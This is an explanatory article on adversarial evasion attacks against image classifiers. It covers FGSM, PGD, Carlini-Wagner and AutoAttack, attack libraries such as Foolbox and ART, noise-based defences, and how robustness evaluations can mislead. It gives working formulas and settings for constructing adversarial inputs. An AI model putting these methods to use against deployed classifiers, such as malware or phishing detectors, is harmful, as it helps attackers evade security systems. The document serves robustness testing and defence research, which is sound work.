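# Adversarial attack libraries and noise-based defences in neural networks: what they protect against

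## What is an adversarial attack, and what counts as a defence?

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate, usually small change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. In the standard case, an attacker shifts the colours of a photograph's pixels by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it another label. Researchers look for such changes with attack libraries, which are software packages that automate the search. They have also proposed many defences. One family of defences adds random noise to the pictures a network learns from, to the pictures it classifies later, or to the numbers inside the network.

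The weakness is older than modern image networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites work from 2004 on fooling linear spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently found a way to construct inputs that fool neural networks. One of them, led by Christian Szegedy, coined the term *adversarial example* for an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. NIST classes these attacks as "evasion", meaning that the attacker changes only the input and not the trained model.

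### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a score for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. For an image, x is a list of numbers. Most of the research uses two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour images in ten classes, such as cats and ships. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, and at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, each photograph is about 150,000 numbers.

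The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the network is on an input x, where θ is the network's parameters (mainly its weights) and y is the correct label. The loss is small when the network gives y a high score. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, a list of slopes showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

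An attacker instead holds θ fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry for every number in the image, and the sign of each entry shows whether to raise or lower that number slightly to increase the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, produces all 3,072 entries in a single backward pass, so finding them takes very little computation.

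### Threat models and budgets

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to answer "dog". So every test needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because nobody could disprove a claim of robustness without one.

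An attacker may want the model to give any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack). The makers of a malware detector, for instance, may care only about malicious programs that it labels harmless.

What the attacker may do is usually a matter of size. Call the change to the input δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest δ allowed, and a norm measures how large δ is:

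- L-infinity is the largest change to any single number.
- L2 is the Euclidean length: square all the changes, add them up, take the square root.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L0 is the count of numbers changed, however far each one moves.

The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest step is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. Changing all 3,072 values by the full eight steps gives a distance of 0.031 in L-infinity, about 1.74 in L2, about 96 in L1 and 3,072 in L0. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the budgets for the public leaderboard of the same name at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, with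 a separate CIFAR-10 ranking for L2 changes of up to 0.5. That L2 budget allows a change of roughly two steps in every value, or of half the full range in a single value.

Such limits are meant to ensure that no change within them alters the true label. This mostly holds, but in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small test with people on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 and estimated human accuracy at only about 90%, because some of the altered images no longer fitted their original label. It is therefore unreasonable to expect a network to score perfectly at this limit.

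Real attackers also don't have to respect a norm. In a case NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, though passing the test proves much less.

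Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, either the scores or just the final label, or has no access at all and builds the attack on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker fully knows how the defence works. They borrow this from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy has the algorithm and keep only an easily replaced key secret.

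### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest attack still in regular use, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It shifts every input number by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, or with 0 where the slope is flat. The attack ignores the size of the slope because an L-infinity budget lets every input number change by up to the same amount, and there is no reason to use less than the full amount.

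A linear classifier shows why this works. Take four inputs, multiply each by a weight, add the results, and answer "cat" if the total is above zero. The picture is a cat, so the attacker wants the total to fall, which means lowering each input with a positive weight and raising each one with a negative weight. With ε = 0.03:

| Weight | Original input | Attacked input | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
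| 2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | −0.060 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | −0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.015 |
| −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | −0.015 |
| **Score** | **0.20** | **0.08** | **−0.120** |

The attack narrowly fails because the score, 0.08, is still above zero. The drop in score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε·m·n for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. Here that is 0.03 × 1 × 4 = 0.12. With 3,072 inputs and the same average weight, the drop would be 0.03 × 1 × 3,072, or about 92, although no single input would have moved any further. For an ordinary picture, or for random noise of the same size as the attack, the terms of the sum have mixed signs and largely cancel, but the attacker's terms all have the same sign.

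For a linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst-case change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier (logistic regression) that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are close to linear in practice. That claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crosses many linear pieces of the network, with the slopes changing from one piece to the next. Tiny changes still add up, which explains how a small budget can do large damage, but one step along the initial slope is not necessarily the best attack.

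### Many steps: projected gradient descent

If the slopes change along the way, the obvious remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again and repeat. This is projected gradient descent, PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. It starts from a random point within the budget and applies the rule

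xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which pulls any number that has strayed outside the budget back to the edge. Suppose a colour value was originally 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8. It may then range from 92 to 108. If it stands at 107 and the next step of 2 would take it to 109, the projection sets it to 108. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the procedure is descent on the negative loss.)

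A many-step search could still get stuck on a weak adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar loss values and no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients will not find examples with much higher loss than PGD finds. This is a conjecture based on experiments, and it assumes that the gradients are informative.

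### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share still classified correctly after a given attack. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is.

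Other attacks drop the fixed budget and search for the smallest change that produces an error. Measuring accuracy under attack over a range of budgets gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy for ε = 0 and falls from there. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, prefer such curves because results can differ considerably between budgets.

Adversarial attacks sharply reduce the accuracy of an undefended network. RobustBench lists a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 model with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that the leaderboard uses, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

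### Adversarial training, the yardstick

Carlini and colleagues use "defence" for any method meant to make a model robust, whether against a real attacker or against rare failures in general. Each defence comes with a threat model. If its designers claim resistance to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that needs a larger change may be informative but does not break the defence.

The defence against which researchers measure the others is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples made afresh as the network learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

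min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights so that the average loss (E, taken over the data) is small even on those worst cases. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the strength of the attack used in training matters. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples and cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% on handwritten digits, but Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger budgets, networks trained this way resist FGSM but not PGD.

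Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD at 8/255, shows how far a robust accuracy depends on who is attacking:

| Attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

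The last row would make the network look almost invulnerable, but RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, lists the same method at 44.04% robust accuracy. Its top entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a step of adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times the computation of a normal training step, and their best model also needed 300 million synthetic images. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. Noise is attractive largely because it promises some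 of the protection with much smaller drawbacks.

### Where noise can enter

A network is a chain of layers. The input is layer 0, and each later layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the results, called activations. Noise can be added at any point in this chain. Adding normally distributed noise to the training images is called Gaussian augmentation. A designer can also add noise to each image the network is given to classify, to the activations of an inner layer, or to the weights. These options are closely related. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), which studies noise in the activations, treats Gaussian augmentation as the same operation at layer 0.

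When noise is added matters at least as much as where. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) groups noise used in training with adversarial training, since both feed the network artificial examples, and puts noise drawn at prediction time in a separate category. Noise is often used at both stages, because a network trained without it loses accuracy when it is added at prediction time.

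When noise is used only in training, the finished network returns the same output for the same image every time. In an unusual example, *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) ran the graphics processor below its normal voltage during training, so that its arithmetic made small random errors in every operation, and restored the voltage afterwards. A white-box attacker can run PGD on the finished network as on any other.

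If a model draws new noise for each prediction, the same picture may get different labels at different times, so robust accuracy needs a new definition. Suppose an altered image still gets the right label nine times in ten. An attacker with one try will probably fail, but the chance that ten independent tries all fail is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, so the threat model has to include the number of tries. Croce and colleagues exclude random classifiers from RobustBench partly for this reason, and partly because the noise disturbs the gradient estimates of standard attacks, which can then fail against a model that is no more robust than before. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to hide fresh random draws, much like a cryptographic key, as long as the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A single random vector that is fixed once and added to every output does not qualify, because anyone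 who can query the model could work it out by subtraction.

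## What does an attack library do?

A researcher could rewrite PGD for every test, since its rule fits into a dozen lines of code, but *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) gives two reasons for sharing a package instead. First, the code for most published attacks was either unavailable or worked with only one framework (software for building networks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow). Second, versions of the same attack often differed in so many details that nobody could compare their results directly.

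### The parts

The Python package Foolbox has separate modules for the model, the criterion for success, the distance measure and the attack, so a tester can swap any one without changing the others.

The model wrapper is a thin layer around the network. It gives every attack the same way to get the scores or the gradient for an image, so an attack written once runs on models from several frameworks. Foolbox also has a composite wrapper, which takes predictions from one model and gradients from another. A tester can use it to run a gradient attack on a model that has no usable gradients, or to build the attack on a substitute model.

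The criterion defines when an attack succeeds. By default, an altered image counts as adversarial if the model's top class is no longer the original one. A tester can instead require a particular wrong class, require the original class to drop out of the top k, or set a threshold on the probability of some class.

The distance measures how much the attack changes the input. The 2017 version of Foolbox offers L-infinity, L0, mean squared and mean absolute distances. Foolbox first divides every value by the range of allowed values, so the same change gives the same distance whether the image is stored as 0–255 or 0–1.

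Rauber and colleagues sort Foolbox's attack algorithms by whether they need the model's gradients, only its scores, or only its final label. The single-pixel attack uses scores and sets one pixel after another to black or white. The Boundary Attack uses only labels. Foolbox also includes very simple attacks that add Gaussian noise, blur the picture or reduce its contrast, and increase the strength of the change until the label changes.

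Anyone who publishes a result should state the library's version number along with the images, attacks, settings, criterion and distance, because even a bug fix in an attack can change the measured robustness.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose we want to measure how well a CIFAR-10 classifier resists L-infinity changes to its input images. RobustBench offers trained models as well as a leaderboard, and its instructions start with a model named Carmon2019Unlabeled. This network was adversarially trained with extra unlabelled images and has a clean accuracy of 89.69%. One line of code loads the model, and another loads the test images.

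The instructions load only 50 images, which is enough to check that the code runs but too few to measure accuracy precisely. At an accuracy near 60%, the sampling error is about seven percentage points on 50 images and about half a point on the full test set of 10,000. The tester should measure clean accuracy first. If it is far below 89.69%, the images were probably prepared incorrectly, and any attack result would be meaningless.

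Next comes PGD, which needs four decisions.

The loss determines the direction in which the attack moves the input. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced an alternative, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. This margin is positive exactly when the model is wrong. The choice of loss affects how strong the attack is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD on 43 models with three step sizes, with and without momentum. Under the setting that was most often the strongest, the models' average accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss.

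The step size in that setting was a quarter of the budget, or 2/255 for a budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten steps of the same size per image in training. Together, these steps can move a colour value by 20/255, which is enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16/255. With much smaller steps, the search might never get that far, and with much larger ones it jumps back and forth across the best point.

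An attack with more iterations takes more computation, since each iteration requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. But Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, so a 1,000-step attack may be hardly stronger than a much shorter one.

Restarts repeat the search from other random starting points within the budget. The tester counts an image as correctly classified only if every run fails to make the model misclassify it, since a real attacker needs just one success.

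The result is a single robust accuracy at 8/255. To get a curve, the tester repeats the attack at other budgets, such as 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 12/255, and plots accuracy against budget. For this model, the curve starts at 89.69% and passes just below 60% at 8/255 if the attack is strong.

### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

PGD is a fixed-budget attack, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that produces an error. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget, because the accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose smallest adversarial change is larger than that budget.

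If a model is tested on ten images and gets one wrong before any attack, that image's distance is 0. For the other nine, the smallest changes the attack finds that fool the model are 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 20, in units of 1/255. At a budget of 4/255, the model still classifies seven images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 70%. At 8/255, it classifies five correctly, and robust accuracy is 50%. Rauber and colleagues prefer to summarise robustness by the average smallest change, here 8.3/255, and they designed Foolbox around that measure. By default, even its FGSM searches for the smallest step along the gradient's signs that changes the label, instead of taking a budget.

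Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2016 is the best-known minimum-norm attack. In its L2 form, without a particular target class, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( z_y − max over i≠y of z_i , 0 )

where δ is the change to the image, z_y is the score of the correct class and the other z_i are the scores of the wrong ones. The first term keeps the change small. The second is a penalty that lasts as long as the correct class is ahead. If the correct class has a score of 5.0 and its nearest rival 3.2, the penalty is 1.8c. Once the rival has caught up, the penalty is zero, and the only way to reduce the total is to shrink the change.

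The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the attack keeps the change small but never causes an error, while too large a value causes an error but changes the image more than necessary. The algorithm therefore looks for the smallest c that works, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. To keep each pixel value between 0 and 1, it writes the value as ½(tanh w + 1) and searches over w.

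Searching over c takes a lot of computation, since every value requires a full optimisation for every image. The later attacks DDN and FMN avoid this search by adjusting the permitted size of the change as they go, tightening it when the current image fools the model and loosening it when it doesn't. But a fixed-budget attack takes less computation when the only goal is to measure how a model performs at 8/255, because it doesn't have to look for the smallest change that fools the model.

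### Seven libraries compared

| Library | Works with | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, JAX | Reference versions of evasion attacks | Almost none |
| Foolbox | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | Evasion, including many label-only and minimum-norm attacks | None |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn, XGBoost and others | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference | Dozens, including Gaussian augmentation |
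| Torchattacks | PyTorch | Evasion | None |
| AdvLib | PyTorch | Evasion | None |
| DeepRobust | PyTorch | Attacks on image and graph networks | Adversarial training and several defences for graphs |
| SecML-Torch | PyTorch | Own versions of PGD, FMN and DDN, others through Foolbox and AdvLib; poisoning | None among its listed features |

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is by far the broadest attack library. Besides evasion, it covers poisoning (tampering with the training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (working out private facts about the training data). Its documentation lists more than 50 evasion attacks, though some are the same attack written for different frameworks. It also lists Gaussian Data Augmentation as a preprocessor, along with JPEG compression and spatial smoothing. ART has a classifier for randomised smoothing and a module that averages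 over Gaussian noise during an attack, so a tester can find the noise defence and the attack on it in one package.

SecML-Torch has few attacks of its own, but it runs those of Foolbox and AdvLib through one interface, so a tester can check one implementation against another. It can also combine several attacks and keep the worst result for each image.

Several of these projects have aged. ART's latest release is version 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, which counts 27,716 downloads in 30 days. In June 2026, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, a listing on opentrain.ai, dated the last change to ART's code to 12 December 2025, the most recent dated work on any of the older libraries. However, releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical security flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10, in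 versions up to 1.20.1. One component loads model files without the safeguard against objects hidden inside them, so it is unsafe to use on files from untrusted sources.

CleverHans looks dormant. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists v4.0.0 as its latest release and showed no new code for almost two years. Foolbox had its last big rewrite when *Foolbox Native* (Rauber et al., 2020) introduced a faster version for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. The copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms (*Foolbox Native*) still lists PyTorch 1.10.1, released in 2021, as the version the developers test with. AdvLib had new code in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms.

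An attack library that is no longer maintained can still produce valid results, because its implementation of an attack such as PGD doesn't become wrong with age. However, the library may stop running on current software, and it lacks newer attacks. These problems matter less for image classifiers, because most researchers now report results from a test distributed as a separate package.

### AutoAttack

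Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because even careful authors were choosing bad attack settings. The user does not tune the attacks and supplies only the model, the images, the norm and the perturbation budget. AutoAttack then runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which every earlier attack has failed.

Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, or APGD, which sets its own step size. The first step is twice the budget, so that the search covers the allowed region quickly. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step and returns to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss. It also halves the step if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last checkpoint. With the standard 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search explores widely at first and then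 refines at shorter intervals. Each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one, as momentum. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD settings on 32 of the 43 models.

The two versions differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, which can fail when a defence scales up the model's scores, even by accident. Suppose the three highest scores are 10, 6 and 2, with the correct class first. The model gives the correct class a probability of about 98%, and the gradient of the loss is small but usable. If all the scores are multiplied by 100, every decision stays the same, but the probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction in which to change the input. Croce and Hein found almost exactly this problem in a published defence, where nearly all the entries of the gradient were zero until they divided the scores by a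 constant.

So the other version uses a loss of their own, the difference of logits ratio (a logit is a raw score):

DLR = −( z_y − max over i≠y of z_i ) / ( z_first − z_third )

where "first" and "third" are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 6 and 2 this is −4/8, or −0.5. For 1,000, 600 and 200 it is −400/800, which is −0.5 again, so rescaling has no effect. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 those are all the wrong classes there are.

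The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the border between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image, steps towards the nearest point on it, and repeats. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It makes random changes in square patches, checks the model's scores, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The point of having four becomes clear when one of them fails. These are results for four published CIFAR-10 defences at a budget of about 8/255, with the accuracy that remains after each attack:

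| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
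| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |

The four attacks give roughly the same result on the model from the walk-through (top row). The neural-level-sets model has vanishing gradients, so it would look almost invulnerable if tested with the cross-entropy attack alone. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the attack that doesn't use gradients did best.

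On 48 of 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than each model's original paper had reported, and on 13 of them the drop was more than ten points. On the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Croce and Hein nevertheless present AutoAttack as a minimum test that every new defence should pass, not as the strongest attack possible.

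Models that draw fresh noise for each prediction need a separate version of the attack. This version averages 20 gradients at the same point for each APGD step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). It leaves out FAB, whose adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise moves them back to the correct side. Square accepts a change only if it improves the attack on average over 20 tries, and stops after 1,000 iterations. Accuracy is the mean of five runs. In all nine tests of randomised defences, accuracy under this version was below the published figure, and in seven it was more than ten points below. The accuracy of one defence that combined adversarial training with randomness fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

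The test is slow on big networks. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) gives times of 114.6 and 177.0 hours on a single V100 graphics card for the top two CIFAR-10 models. Many researchers therefore use quicker tests. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40-step PGD for most of their experiments and accepted readings about one point too high. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB and used a quarter of the test images, which raised its figures by about half a point. Leaving out attacks can be harmless. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), FAB and Square found nothing that the two APGD versions had missed. But the table above shows that this depends on the defence.

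### RobustBench and the current record

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model in the same way. A new entry needs a public paper and normally the trained weights, and Croce and colleagues run the test themselves. They admit a model only if its gradient with respect to the input is generally non-zero, it always gives the same output for the same input, and it does not solve an optimisation problem for each prediction.

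The second condition excludes every defence that draws noise at prediction time, but a network that had noise only in training is eligible. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can help, but object that no standard test measures its benefit reliably. Averaging over the noise often works, but sometimes a defence needs an attack designed specifically for it, which is not feasible for every leaderboard entry. They would rather leave out some good defences than list bad ones with inflated scores, and say they will lift the restriction once a reliable standard test exists. Stalder and colleagues, whose 2026 model adds noise to every image it classifies, compared it with the leaderboard themselves and placed it second on AutoAttack and third overall.

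AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of deterministic models. The software prints a warning if Square, which uses less information about the model than the gradient attacks, lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what they achieve. This rule was prompted by k-winners-take-all, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square 30 times instead of once. The leaderboard therefore lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that anybody has achieved, and ranks models by the lower figure.

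That second column determines which network holds the record. The highest CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 in RobustBench's AutoAttack column is 75.28%, held by *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds an operator to a network after adversarial training. Just before each activation function, the operator replaces every value close to its channel's average with that average, which removes small disturbances there. But the operator is flat around the average, so an attack has no slope to follow there. When testers used BPDA to give APGD a usable substitute for the missing slope, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without the operator. A second network with MeanSparse fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of its plain version. This evidence suggests that the operator made the networks harder to test without making them more robust.

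The best CIFAR-10 result in the L-infinity ranking is still the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. The record was 66.56% in March 2021 and 71.07% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that size alone will raise it much further. They estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked images with present methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

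## When can a library's verdict be trusted?

Anyone can verify an adversarial example by giving the altered image to the model, checking that the label is wrong and measuring the change, however crude the attack was. When an attack fails, there is no such example to check. The model may be robust, but the attack may also have had too few steps, an unsuitable loss or a bug. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence succeeds only if no attack can get past it, and nobody can run every attack.

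Researchers often trust a library's verdict when they shouldn't. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) note in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that 13 defences published after Carlini and colleagues' 2019 testing guidelines still had inflated results. The cause can be a fault in the library, a mistake in how the tester used it, or model gradients that provide no useful direction for the attack.

### The same attack in different libraries

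In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, Torchattacks and DeepRobust) and from the attack inventors' own code. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models. Each set of models included one undefended network, and most of the others were adversarially trained.

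Every attack ran with its default settings and could use at most a combined 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. Once an attack has used up its passes, AttackBench returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the code keeps running but makes no more progress. AttackBench also saves the best adversarial example from the whole run, even if the library would have discarded it.

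To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues compare its curve of accuracy against budget with that of an imaginary best attack. For each image, this best attack has the smallest adversarial change that any of the implementations found. The optimality of attack i on one model is

ξᵢ = ( ρ·ε₀ − Aᵢ ) / ( ρ·ε₀ − A* )

where ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero, and Aᵢ and A* are the areas under the two curves up to ε₀. Take the earlier example of ten images, one of them wrong from the start, with smallest changes that averaged 8.3/255 and went up to 20/255. Suppose no attack can do better. In units of 1/255, ρ·ε₀ is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The area under the curve equals the average smallest change, so A* is 8.3. An attack that needs 10.4 on average, counting any image it never fools as 20, scores (18 − 10.4) / (18 − 8.3), or 78%. An attack that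 finds nothing scores 0%. The final score is the average over all the models for that dataset.

No attack reached 100%, which is a good argument for running several. The best L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10 was the targeted version of APGD, with 97.6%. But the score for a single algorithm depended heavily on whose code it was:

| APGD on | Better code | Weaker code |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 90.9% (original) | 25.6% (ART) |
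| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 97.5% (original) | 77.5% (ART) |
| ImageNet, L2 | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original) |

Cinà and colleagues attribute the L1 gap to ART's default of starting APGD from five random points, where the original code and AdvLib use one. More starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they all share the same 2,000 passes. APGD also needs a fixed budget, so AttackBench runs it up to ten times to find the smallest budget that works. The search begins at an L1 budget of 10, halves it after each success and doubles it after each failure until it has a lower and an upper limit, then searches between them. Ten runs of 100 steps use all 2,000 passes, so if every run made five full starts of 100 steps, the passes would be gone after two runs, at budgets of 10 and 5. On one of the CIFAR-10 models, the best attacks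 need L1 changes of less than about 2, which such a search would never reach.

So the low score comes mostly from the test's rules. A tester who runs ART's APGD at one budget, with no limit on passes, should do at least as well with five starts as with one, so the default is a drawback only when computing time is short. The L1 comparison is also slightly unfair, because the 90.9% is for a version of APGD designed for the L1 norm and the 25.6% is for ordinary APGD. On one model where Cinà and colleagues plotted both, the L1 version scored 88.5% and ordinary APGD 72.4%.

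The original code did very well on CIFAR-10 but badly on ImageNet, so good results on one dataset don't guarantee good results on another. The original code used cross-entropy as its loss, while AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR) by default, and neither choice is a bug.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors and describe three of them. The original code of the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes if some images are still classified correctly after its first step, Torchattacks' DeepFool fails on certain labels, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN runs past the end of a list. All three are crashes, which do little harm because the tester notices them.

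Pintor and colleagues found a less obvious bug in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. All four returned the last image of the search, even when only an earlier image had fooled the model. On one defence, the bug hid successful attacks on 23% of the test images. They found it in CleverHans 4.0.0, which is still that library's latest release.

### DEEPSEC, a test that went wrong

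Good code doesn't make up for a badly designed experiment. Ling and colleagues built DEEPSEC, a platform that put 16 attacks and 13 defences behind one interface, and concluded in 2019 that all the defences were more or less effective. Carlini (2019) replied in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that most of them had no robustness against the strongest known attacks.

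His main objection was that Ling and colleagues made adversarial examples on an undefended model and tested the defended models on those, instead of attacking the defences directly. This makes a defence look much stronger than it is, as happened with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

The attacks were also faulty. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, DEEPSEC's FGSM fooled the model on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version fooled the same model on 66%. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Ling and colleagues had not reported this variation, which is large enough that many of the differences between their attacks could have been due to chance.

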